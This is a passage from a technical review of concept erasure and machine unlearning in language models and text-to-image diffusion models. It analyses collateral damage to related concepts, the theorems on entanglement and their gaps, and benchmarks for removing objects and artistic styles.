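| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU were practically tied before the further training. The clearest advantage of PISCES is that less of the knowledge came back after that training, though Gemma still returned to about half of its original accuracy on the target and Llama to about two thirds.

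PISCES can erase only what the dictionary contains. It worked best for concepts with clear features of their own, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which had none. The researchers judged whether each selected feature represented its target, so a feature for sports in general did not count as one for baseball. The better the features matched the concept, the less the model retained of it (a correlation of −0.72 across the eleven concepts). Erasing a concept with many selected features tended to leave the model with less general knowledge (a correlation of −0.64), probably because rebuilding the vectors adds small errors each time.

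If a concept is spread over many features, a developer therefore has to choose between leaving some of it in the model and damaging the rest of the model. Eleven concepts are too few to show how much the damage grows as more of a concept is removed.

### Choosing a dictionary for the job

Leask and colleagues still see a use for sparse autoencoders, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. The PISCES results support the view that sparse autoencoders are useful, since PISCES beat methods that use no dictionary, and its results didn't require the features to be atomic or unique.

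A useful unit can also be a group of features. Zhang and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on image data to identify pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. The best single feature had an F1 score of 0.446, while selecting only pictures that activated all five features in a group gave a score of 0.768. Each feature was too broad by itself, but requiring all five excluded most of the false matches. Such a group is more useful for recognising tench than for deleting the concept, because deleting all five features would also affect everything else that activates any of them. To avoid this, an edit would have to apply only when all five were active.

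This practical reply is convincing, but accepting it means accepting that a dictionary cannot settle what counts as one concept. It also gives little guidance on how large the dictionary should be. Leask and colleagues deleted up to 50 features at a time and measured how selectively this affected the intended class. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, but not consistently, so a developer would have to test each candidate dictionary on the concept to be removed. To run that test for "horse", the developer needs examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, and so must already have decided which group mules belong in.

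## Overlap between concepts and the cost of removal

Removing the concept of horses from a model may also damage its concept of donkeys, even if the developer has settled which animals count as horses. This can happen if the model uses much of the same internal structure for both, which researchers call entanglement. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a theorem that sets a minimum on the side effects of erasing an entangled concept from an image generator. If the theorem holds, no future method can get below that minimum.

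### A minimum on side effects

The theorem assumes a detector that gives a yes or no for every picture and every concept. For each prompt, the researchers take the average activation at one cross-attention layer, halfway through the denoising. The activation region for "horse" is the set of activations from prompts whose pictures contain a horse, according to the detector. They widen every region by a radius ρ so that it includes nearby activations. The overlap coefficient κ (kappa) is then:

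κ = (volume of the horse region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (total volume of the horse region)

It is 0 if horses have a region to themselves and 1 if other concepts cover all of it.

Two numbers describe an edited model. The highest probability, over all prompts, that the model draws a horse is at most ε, so perfect erasure means ε = 0. The average distance that the edit moves activations for prompts about other concepts is at most γ. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

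- Smoothness: if a prompt's activation moves by a distance d, the probability of a horse changes by at most L × d, for some constant L.
- Minimum displacement: erasing horses moves every activation in the horse region by at least some distance Δ.

The argument then has three steps:

1. Prompts in the horse region produced horses before the edit and do so with probability ε at most afterwards. By smoothness, their activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
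2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit moves at least that share of the other concepts' prompts too.
3. The average movement for other concepts is therefore at least κ times the minimum from step 1:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimate κ as 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle", and L as 0.174. With ε at 0.05, the minimum average movement is about 4.4 for horses and 1.5 for castles. Erasing "horse" with a method called TRUST moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.1 for castles and cars. Whenever κ is above zero, the theorem rules out erasing a concept perfectly without moving anything else.

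### Gaps in the proof

A detector that counts mules as horses gives a different horse region from one that doesn't, so κ and the minimum also differ. The theorem doesn't determine which minimum applies to "horse" as people use the word.

Step 1 treats every prompt in the horse region as certain to produce a horse, although a prompt is included if just one of its sampled pictures contains a horse. If "a field in summer" produces horses 40 percent of the time, the edit only has to lower that probability from 0.4 to ε, so the required movement is (0.4 − ε)/L.

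The largest gap is in step 2, which infers a share of other concepts' prompts from a share of the horse region, though the two can be very different. Wang and colleagues' vocabulary has 64 concepts besides "horse", and they report that only seven of these overlap with it appreciably. If the non-target prompts are divided equally among the 64, as the theorem specifies, then at most 7/64 of them, or 11 percent, can fall in the overlap, but the proof requires at least 81 percent.

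The appendix fills this gap by assuming that the share of prompts is at least κ, a condition it calls mass-volume regularity. According to the appendix, this holds when activations are spread roughly evenly within each region, but an even spread isn't enough. If the other concepts together occupy ten times the volume of the horse region, an overlap covering 81 percent of the horse region covers only about 8 percent of theirs. Averaging over only the seven overlapping concepts would make the assumption more plausible, but would still require knowing how many donkey activations lie near horses. The estimate of κ instead counts how many horse activations lie near donkeys or other neighbours.

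Step 2 also extends the minimum movement from the horse region to everything within the radius ρ, on the grounds that movement varies continuously. Continuity guarantees similar movement only for activations that are close enough together, and ρ, the median distance between two horse activations, may be too large. Two prompts with nearly identical activations at one layer can also differ in their text or at other layers, so an edit could affect them differently.

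The smoothness assumption excludes some ways of erasing a concept. A system could generate each picture normally, run the theorem's detector on it and discard any picture with a horse in it. It would never show a horse, and donkeys would be unaffected. The theorem still holds, because its limit applies only to edits that work by moving activations, and this filter moves none.

The problem also arises with SEOT, a method Wang and colleagues tested that adjusts the numbers representing the prompt's text. They left SEOT out of one set of measurements because it caused no measurable movement at the layer they were using. Yet when SEOT erased "bear", 94 percent of the pictures no longer counted as bears, and accuracy on similar animals fell by about a third. For smoothness to hold at that layer, L would have to be so large that the theorem's minimum would be close to zero.

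Finally, the theorem limits the movement of activations, not the loss of quality. Smoothness means a small movement can't change a picture much, but a large movement may also change it very little. When ESD, an older method that retrains the model to steer away from the target, erased "dog", it moved activations for puppies, labradors and similar concepts by 235 on average. The harsher method STEREO moved them by 257. These distances are sums over the whole layer, so they are much larger than the averages above. The model kept 93.5 percent of its accuracy on those concepts after ESD, but 1.8 percent after STEREO.

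The theorem gives a reason to expect some harm from methods that move whole regions of activations, but it doesn't show that erasing horses must harm pictures of donkeys. Only experiments can show how much harm there is.

### Thirteen methods and ten targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on five targets: castle, cat, horse, bear and dog. They generated pictures from prompts naming the target, and their erasure score is the percentage that a classifier labels as something else. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on a list of related concepts, as a percentage of the original model's. They calculated the same percentage for unrelated concepts such as cactuses and jellyfish. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods.

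| Method | What it changes | Erasure | Neighbour preservation | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | parameters, by a formula | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | the representation of the prompt | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| TRUST | selected neurons, by retraining | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | added components that block the target | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | parameters, trained against prompts that revive the target | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
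| STEREO | parameters, trained against artificial words that revive the target | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the thirteen methods averaged above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbour preservation. On individual targets, SEOT and AdvUnlearn both exceeded these thresholds for "castle". In a further test of four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, ESD exceeded them for "snake". "Castle" and "snake" have the lowest κ of all the targets, 0.27 and 0.37.

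STEREO allows the fairest comparison between targets because it erased at least 93 percent of each. Its neighbour preservation fell steadily as κ rose, from 31.96 for "castle" to 1.81 for "dog", which has a κ of 0.89. The pattern was much weaker across the five additional targets, where average preservation over the four methods fell only from 65.0 for "snake" to 58.8 for "car", although κ more than doubled. The choice of method mattered more than κ. For "snake", preservation was 81.3 with ESD and 25.1 with STEREO.

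κ also depends on the denoising step and the model. For "castle" it is 0.27 halfway through the denoising but 0.77 after the first ten of the 50 steps. In SDXL, a newer generator, it is 0.72. The order of the targets changes much less than the values, so κ is more useful for ranking targets than for calculating a minimum.

### When the neighbours are dogs

The neighbours listed for "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. A method that removed every dog and nothing else would score 0 on neighbour preservation, so STEREO's 1.81 is almost exactly what a request to forget dogs requires. ESD scored 93.5, so the model could still draw nearly all of them.

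The other lists mix subtypes with concepts outside the target. The table separates the two and gives the score of an ideal method, which would remove all the subtypes and leave everything else intact.

| Target | κ | Subtypes on the list | Others on the list | Ideal score | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | none | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 100 | 32.0 |
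| Cat | 0.77 | kitten | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 80 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, stallion, foal | donkey, zebra, mule | 43 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub | koala | 20 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | none | 0 | 1.8 |

The ideal method would average 49, so it could never have passed 80. Its score also falls in the same order as STEREO's, because the share of subtypes on the list rises with κ. These five targets therefore can't show whether greater overlap causes more damage to neighbours or whether the lists for high-κ targets contain more things that ought to disappear. Some of the assignments are debatable, since a citadel might count as a castle and a tiger as a cat, but a labrador is clearly a dog and not a neighbour of dogs.

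Subtypes account for much of κ as well. Wang and colleagues report that mares alone cover 78 percent of the sampled horse activations. Adding ponies raises this to 81 percent, and the other five concepts add nothing. On their own, donkeys cover 41 percent, zebras 30 percent and mules 22 percent. The overlap between horses and animals that aren't horses is therefore between 41 and 81 percent.

The paper doesn't give preservation scores for each neighbour separately, but the averages limit how high those scores could be. STEREO's 14.7 for "horse" is an average over seven concepts. Even if the four subtypes had disappeared completely, the model would have kept at most 34 percent of its accuracy on donkeys, zebras and mules. The same calculation for "cat" gives at most 35 percent for lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs. For "castle", which has no clear subtypes on its list, the figure is 32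 percent.

STEREO did serious collateral damage, but these three figures don't show it rising with κ. If some mares or kittens survived, the true neighbours of horses and cats fared worse than these limits, and a trend could reappear. When STEREO removed horses, accuracy on unrelated concepts also fell to 27 percent, damage so broad that the loss of donkeys can't be attributed to their similarity to horses. For cats and castles, accuracy on unrelated concepts stayed at 90 and 96 percent, so the damage was concentrated on similar concepts.

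Tests of ESD in FLUX, a generator with a different design, give similar evidence. Erasing "castle" left 40.5 percent of the accuracy on related buildings and 98.9 percent on unrelated concepts. Wang and colleagues could not measure κ usefully in FLUX because their estimate was close to 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots.

The five additional targets don't resolve the problem, because almost all their listed neighbours are subtypes. The neighbours for "snake" are anaconda, boa, cobra, garter snake, king snake, python and rattlesnake. ESD succeeded on this target in the sense that prompts for a snake rarely produced a picture labelled "snake". But the model still drew cobras and pythons about four fifths as well as before, which most people would call a failure to remove snakes.

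The theorem itself has the same difficulty. Its detector can apply both "dog" and "labrador" to one picture, and an accurate detector will do so for every labrador. Perfectly erasing "dog" then requires erasing "labrador" too. This follows from the definitions, so no theorem about activations is needed to show it.

Other researchers build the hierarchy into the request. *DyME* (2025) defines a target as a character, a series or a whole brand, and marks everything under it for removal. More of the individual concepts leaked as the scope widened. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) clusters a list of targets by similarity and asks a language model to name what each cluster has in common, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. It then suppresses each cluster as a group.

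A test can also use siblings as neighbours. In *ICED*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 17 broad classes of pictures, each with four subgroups, and had a model forget one subgroup per class while keeping the other three. Damage to a sibling is clearly collateral, so this test is fairer than asking a model to forget dogs and keep beagles.

Lin and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the side effects. They describe a picture as a sum of concept vectors, each with a strength. Subtracting the target's vectors changes the picture's score for another concept by at most η times their total strength, where η is the greatest similarity between that concept and any removed vector. For example, if the vectors for "horse" have a total strength of 0.6 and their greatest similarity to "donkey" is 0.5, the donkey score changes by at most 0.3. If their greatest similarity to "truck" is 0.05, the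 truck score changes by at most 0.03. Separable concepts are therefore safe to remove by subtraction. However, the proof doesn't cover the paper's actual method, which retrains the model instead of subtracting vectors.

### How damage spreads to similar examples

For a request to delete particular training examples, a model retrained without them shows what an unlearned model should retain. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned models with retrained ones to explain why unlearning does the most damage close to the forget set.

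Their simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts a number as the dot product of an example x and the parameters θ. One step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f, whose correct value is y_f, changes the parameters to:

θ + 2s(x_f·θ − y_f)x_f

Here s is the step size. The prediction for any other example x_q therefore changes by:

2s(x_f·θ − y_f)(x_q·x_f)

Only x_q·x_f in this expression differs among the other examples, so an example's similarity to the deleted one determines how much its prediction moves. Dolgova and Stich proved that the expected extra squared error, compared with retraining, is proportional to (x_q·x_f)², apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If a deleted horse has a similarity of 0.8 to a donkey, 0.4 to a deer and 0 to a truck, the extra error is four times as large for the donkey as for the deer, and zero for the truck.

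They found a similar pattern for methods that replace the labels of deleted examples with random ones. The damage to an example depends on how much of it lies in the directions that the deleted examples span. Further training on all the retained data can restore the right predictions for that data, but not necessarily for new pictures that share features with the deleted examples.

Dolgova and Stich then deleted half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100 and compared several methods on an image classifier. The table gives percent accuracy for retraining, for gradient ascent and for their own method, Local Teacher Distillation.

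| Pictures | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| Couches still in the training data | 99.7 | 66.6 | 97.4 |
| New couches | 49.6 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| New pictures of all kinds | 72.1 | 69.6 | 70.8 |

Gradient ascent scores only 2.5 points below retraining in the last row, but 18.6 points below on new couches and 33.1 points below on the couches it should have kept.

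The local teacher is a small classifier trained only on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Its predictions replace random labels as the targets for the deleted pictures, since a retrained model would still recognise many of them as couches. When the teacher was trained on the least similar pictures instead, the final model recognised only 15.9 percent of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4 percent for a retrained model.

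These results support the idea that damage spreads from one example to another through shared features, and the derivation shows exactly how this happens in a simple model. The results also show that overlap alone doesn't determine the amount of damage. Every method started from the same kind of trained classifier, with the same overlap between deleted and retained couches, but better targets made the damage much smaller. However, the local teacher is designed for an easier task than Wang and colleagues' methods, imitating retraining rather than stopping the model from recognising couches.

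### Training models with less entanglement

A direct test of whether entanglement causes collateral damage would vary only the entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this by training six language models on the same data.

They used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed to collect knowledge of one topic in a small part of a model. Training normally calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would lower the loss, and updates all the parameters accordingly. Selective gradient masking reserves some parameters for the chosen topic, here biology, and treats three groups of text differently:

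- For text labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change. The training program sets the gradients of all the others to zero.
- For some of the other text, the program sets the reserved parameters to zero before the prediction, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- For the remaining text, training proceeds normally.

A developer removes biology afterwards by setting the reserved parameters to zero. This works even if some biology text has no label. Once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, training on unlabelled biology text also changes mostly those parameters, an effect called absorption. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted topic, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less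 than one percent as many.

Wybitul and colleagues used the masking to separate biology from other topics, and left the reserved parameters in place. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, where a topic classifier had marked articles as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. They applied the masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training, depending on the model.

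The researchers checked that entanglement had fallen by comparing the final-layer activations for biology articles with those for other articles. More masking increased the distance between the two groups on all three measures, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent masking.

They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model, without using information about the masking. The first, weighted gradient ascent, concentrates on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the other topics while pushing the parameters away from their starting values. The third was representation misdirection. The researchers compared how much the loss on other topics had risen by the time the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

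With weighted gradient ascent and representation misdirection, removal did about four times less damage to the least entangled models than to the model trained without masking. With weight divergence regularisation it did about 1.3 times less, and the margins of error overlapped. However, under representation misdirection, the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the least entangled ones, although its activations were much less separated.

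The results were less consistent for medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the topics closest to biology. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the least entangled models. Weight divergence regularisation showed the same order, but the errors overlapped, and representation misdirection showed no clear order. None of the methods trained on these topics, so nothing protected them during unlearning. Their boundary with biology is also the least certain, because an article about a disease can be filed under medicine and still contain a good deal of biology.

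This is the best evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral damage. Wang and colleagues compared different concepts within a model, and those concepts differ in many ways besides κ. Here the data, target and unlearning methods were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

It is less certain which property of the models was responsible. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking is designed to concentrate biology in a few parameters, so damage might have fallen because the unlearning methods could change those parameters and leave the rest alone, rather than because the activations were further apart. Researchers would need models in which biology is equally concentrated but differently entangled to separate the two explanations. There was also only one model for each amount of masking, so chance differences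 in training could explain exceptions such as the 20 percent model.

For a developer, the exact cause may matter less than the fact that training can make a concept easier to remove later. Entanglement isn't a fixed property of a concept, and the large difference in κ for "castle" between two image generators is consistent with this. However, masking slowed Shilov and colleagues' model by about 6 percent in learning general knowledge.

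Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a related method on larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to each layer for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a topic always trained that topic's module but only sometimes trained the shared parameters. Letting the text train the shared parameters more often made the model better at the topic but made its knowledge of the topic harder to separate out. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module removed much of what the model had learned about its topic, and the separation improved with model size.

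These topics are broad, and the text was labeled largely by where it was published. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. Biology and medicine are closer to this case than nuclear physics and Lisp.

A developer also has to choose the topic before training begins, so the method doesn't help with an existing model. But borderline cases need not be labelled in advance. Shilov and colleagues suggest leaving ambiguous examples in the unlabelled group, so a developer separating horses could leave mules unlabelled, and absorption would determine how much of what the model learns about them ends up in the horse parameters. No one has tested whether the result would match anyone's idea of a horse, and Spanish and English offer few borderline cases to learn from.

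## Objects and artistic styles in image generators

People agree on what counts as an example of most everyday objects, so a request to forget cups should leave few borderline cases. The boundaries of artistic styles are less certain, because even an art historian might hesitate to say where Van Gogh's style ends. Researchers use the same erasure methods on objects and styles, so the two can be compared.

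### Cups and wine glasses

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* starts with 79 kinds of object, from bicycles to toothbrushes. A prompt can specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave out any of these, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object. When the target is "cup", the model should forget "cup" and its 63 variants, such as "small red wooden cup". It should still be able to generate everything else, including bottles, bowls and wine glasses.

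This boundary is sharp partly because the list of objects is short. It doesn't include mugs, goblets or measuring cups, so nobody had to decide whether those count as cups.

The researchers tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, using CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested object. The unedited model produced the right object about 92 percent of the time. After erasure, 23 to 34 percent of the pictures that should no longer have shown the target still did, depending on the method, and accuracy on everything else fell to between 53 and 67 percent.

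The target survived mostly in prompts that were far from its bare name. Every method for erasing "bird" stopped the model from drawing a bird when prompted with "bird", but not when prompted with "red bird". The model drew the target more often as the prompt gained adjectives. A red bird is still a bird, so these are failures under any definition of the concept. Damage to other objects was instead worst for those closest to the target. Erasing "blue couch", for example, also removed blue chairs.

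For the four methods with separate figures for "cup" in the paper, accuracy on cups fell from about 92 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, but accuracy on wine glasses also fell, from 91 percent to between 41 and 48 percent. Hardly anyone who asked a model to forget cups would expect its accuracy on wine glasses to fall by about half, even though someone might call a metal wine glass a cup.

The researchers also erased 11 broad categories and then asked for pictures of their members. After they erased "vehicle", between 92 and 95 percent of the pictures of members such as cars and buses still counted as vehicles, almost as many as before. In seven of the categories, the figure stayed above 80 percent with every method. Some categories are odd, since "furniture" includes potted plants and "indoor" includes teddy bears, and a person who wanted furniture removed might be glad to keep the plants.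 The vehicle result doesn't have this problem, because a bus is clearly a vehicle.

Listing every variant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers erased "couch" and all its variants at once, the models still drew couches. Erasing the same variants one after another worked better.

Adjectives can also end up on the wrong object. After the researchers erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the second object took on the target's adjective 35 percent of the time before erasure and 52 to 61 percent of the time afterwards.

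### Four kinds of neighbour

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that sorts a target's neighbours by how they are related to it:

- Visual similarity: after erasing cats, the model should still draw tigers and cheetahs.
- Similar artists: after erasing Van Gogh, it should still imitate Cézanne and Émile Bernard.
- Subset and superset: after erasing goldfish, it should still draw guppies and koi.
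- Word pairs: after erasing the sun, it should still draw the moon.

Despite its group's name, the goldfish example tests siblings, because a koi is not a kind of goldfish. EraseBench also lists words that should disappear along with the target, such as "kitten" for "cat", but Wang and colleagues' tests treat "kitten" as a neighbour to preserve. A method that removes kittens therefore scores better on EraseBench and worse on the other tests.

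The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten objects and fifteen artists. MACE and Receler both add small trained components to the model, and Receler also trains against prompts designed to bring the target back.

| Method | Target objects | Similar objects | Target artists | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
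| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

All five methods harmed similar artists more than similar objects. With Receler, the model kept 77 percent of its original accuracy on similar objects but only 33 percent on similar artists. The comparison isn't controlled, because the artists on the list may be closer to one another than the objects are. For example, Mary Cassatt, whose style suffered when the researchers erased Degas, was his friend and exhibited with him.

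Receler also reduced accuracy on words often paired with the target, from 88.5 to 57.5 percent, so erasing a concept can damage others that are linked to it mainly because people mention them together.

Amara and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the retain set, one at a time, while erasing "cat". Images of the protected animals improved, but the model gradually began generating cats again. The evidence is sample pictures rather than measured rates, but it suggests that these methods could not cleanly separate cats from big cats, even when the retain set specified which animals to keep.

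### How far the damage spreads

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on 25 others. The 25 form five groups, including dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments, and they generated 500 pictures of each.

Erasing the English springer, a spaniel, made the model much worse at drawing the other four dog breeds. It had little effect outside that group, except on oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells). The unedited model drew these two correctly only about 60 percent of the time, and almost any erasure lowered that rate. Erasures in the other groups followed the same pattern. Erasing "Van Gogh" barely affected the 25 objects, apart from oboes and bell cotes.

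We would expect local damage because concepts overlap. But Bui and colleagues also found that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. A similarity score that is the same in both directions can't fully explain this difference.

Dog breeds are a useful test because breeders have written standards for them. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased the bluetick, an American hound, with ten methods. MACE removed it completely but reduced accuracy on other breeds from 100 percent to 46. The researchers' own method weakens the target's direction in the text representation, adds back information about its neighbours, and then clears remaining traces from the parts of the picture where they appear. It also removed the bluetick completely, and accuracy on other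 breeds was 76 percent. When the same method erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, accuracy on other breeds was 79 percent, but the model still drew the retriever 16 percent of the time. A written standard for a breed therefore doesn't guarantee that a method can remove it without affecting others.

### Choosing a replacement

Many methods redirect a target instead of just suppressing it. To erase "cat", for example, they change the model so that it treats the word as if the prompt had another word, or nothing, in its place. This replacement is called the anchor.

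Bui and colleagues compared seven anchors for each of five targets. Synonyms, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", caused the least damage but also removed the least. Unrelated words did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best anchors for protecting other concepts were closely related concepts that were not synonyms, such as another spaniel for the English springer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, turned this into a procedure for choosing both the anchor and the neighbours to protect:

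1. A language model lists siblings of the target, meaning concepts in the same parent category that exclude the target's defining attributes.
2. A smaller language model measures how strongly each sibling suggests words associated with the target, such as "wound" and "stain" for blood. The procedure keeps the siblings with the weakest associations.
3. The procedure substitutes each remaining sibling for the target in ordinary prompts and measures how natural the result is. The most natural one becomes the anchor.
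4. The next best siblings go into the retain set.

This procedure turns cats into dogs, corgis into dachshunds and Spider-Man into Batman. On nine objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 0.5 percent of pictures, compared with 35.6 percent when the anchor was always "ground". Accuracy on neighbours was almost the same, at 92.5 percent with the procedure and 91.6 percent with "ground". In a separate experiment on ten targets, sibling anchors weakened neighbours less than unrelated anchors did (2.3 percent compared with 4.5 percent), but they also weakened the target less (16 percent compared with 25 percent).

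The lists used to test SELECT also contain a contradiction. The model should forget "feline" as a synonym of "cat" but keep lions and tigers, which are felines. It should also forget "canine" along with "dog" but keep wolves. SELECT did well on both requirements for cats, because a model can stop drawing cats for the word "feline" and still draw tigers for the word "tiger". The test checks prompts one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining concepts are consistent.

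Another method shows why protecting close neighbours can be costly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, edit a matrix W that the cross-attention layers apply to text vectors. Let c be the target's vector, a the anchor's vector, and r the part of c that is perpendicular to every protected concept's vector. For a single target, the edit adds this to W:

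ΔW = W(a − c)rᵀ / ‖r‖²

The formula has three consequences:

- A protected vector p is perpendicular to r, so ΔW doesn't change how the model processes it.
- For the target, r·c = ‖r‖², so the new matrix turns c into Wa, exactly what the old one produced for the anchor.
- For any other vector q, the output changes by W(a − c) × (r·q)/‖r‖².

Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the developer protects one neighbour. If the neighbour's cosine similarity to the target is 0.5, r has length 0.87, and the output for an unprotected concept can change by up to 1.15 times as much as the output for the target. If the similarity is 0.9, r has length 0.44 and the limit rises to 2.3 times. Protecting a very close neighbour can therefore move the damage to a concept the developer forgot to list. If the target's vector is a combination of the protected vectors, r is zero and no edit of this kind can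 remove the target.

In Stable Diffusion, the protection is not exact even for listed concepts, because the text encoder's output for a word also depends on the word's position and the surrounding words. The method still did well on ten kinds of object. When one was the target, only 0.8 percent of pictures showed it, and accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. But the objects, such as chain saws, churches and French horns, are easy to tell apart.

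The same experiments show that erasing a concept can depend heavily on how it is named. The standard version of UCE edits only the last word of a phrase, so it turned "golf ball" into something like "golf sphere", and the model still drew golf balls 56 percent of the time.

### What belongs to a style

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* groups objects before erasing them, placing jays and macaws under "bird", for example. Developers who group objects this way can rely on fairly well-established categories, but styles have no comparable hierarchy. Van Gogh belongs under post-impressionism, but so do Cézanne and Gauguin, whose paintings look quite different from his. When Amara and colleagues used "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh, the model still had trouble with related concepts.

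The extension of "Van Gogh's style" could be the works he painted, anything that looks like them, or whatever a generator produces when the prompt contains his name. These definitions disagree about quite ordinary pictures:

| Generated picture | A work he painted | Looks like his work | Prompt has his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close copy of *The Starry Night*, requested by title | in | in | out |
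| Tokyo in thick, swirling strokes, requested by describing the brushwork | out | in | out |
| A dark scene of peasants at supper, requested as "Van Gogh in 1885" | in if it copies *The Potato Eaters* | unclear | in |
| A photograph of the queue outside the Van Gogh Museum | out | out | in |

Researchers often combine different definitions of a concept. For example, the prompts for testing SELECT on artists include "Image in the style of" and "A reproduction of art by", each followed by the artist's name. The first describes a manner of painting and the second an existing work, but the results for both are averaged together.

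Double Projections also mixes style with subject matter when it scores the removal of five artists. It uses CLIP to compare each picture with descriptive labels written by ChatGPT. Van Gogh's labels include "post-impressionist art" and "colorful landscape", but also "sunflower painting", "wheat field artwork" and "cypress trees". Andy Warhol's include both "screen printing" and "Campbell's soup can".

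An evaluator will misclassify some pictures whichever way they use these labels. If only the artist's name counts as the target, a wheat field in Van Gogh's brushwork can pass as a successful removal because CLIP matches it more closely to "wheat field artwork". If the descriptive labels also count, anyone's painting of sunflowers can count as a failure. Van Gogh's choice of subjects could reasonably be considered part of his style, but a developer who accepts this has to remove some sunflowers along with the brushwork.

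Copyright law protects the expression in a particular work. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*, the US Copyright Office (2024) explains that copyright does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work. A picture that closely copies a protected painting's composition and details may therefore infringe, while a new scene in the same style generally doesn't. Removing a whole style goes beyond preventing copies of protected works, and Van Gogh's copyrights have long expired.

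### Scoring the removal of a style

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark released in 2024, avoids much of the ambiguity by making its own styles. Software redrew photographs of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles, with names such as "Crayon", "Mosaic" and "Van Gogh". Every style covers the same photographs, so a picture's subject doesn't reveal its style. One classifier identifies the style of each generated picture and another identifies the object. Together they measure whether the erased style is gone, whether other styles remain and whether the model can still draw the objects.

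SAeUron's very good results for styles came from this benchmark. They show that a method can remove a visual effect that software applied consistently to a set of photographs. They are weaker evidence that a method can remove the style of a painter who chose his own subjects and whose style changed during his career.

A second approach uses CLIP to compare pictures with an artist's name. In the SELECT experiments, researchers erased 100 artists and kept another 100. Before erasure, the average similarity score was 29.7 for the erased group and 29.0 for the retained group. MACE lowered these scores to 22.5 and 28.2 with the anchor "art", and to 21.8 and 28.1 with SELECT's anchors. The gap between the groups was slightly wider with SELECT's anchors, but no score marks the point where a style is absent. The test also doesn't focus on similar styles, because the researchers fixed the 100 retained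 artists in advance. They couldn't use SELECT's protected siblings, since some of those were among the artists being erased.

Double Projections reports CLIP's results as accuracies. Its table compares the new method with two older ones, using averages over the five artists.

| Method | Accuracy on the erased artist | Loss of accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.5 | – |
| ESD | 21.0 | 8.8 |
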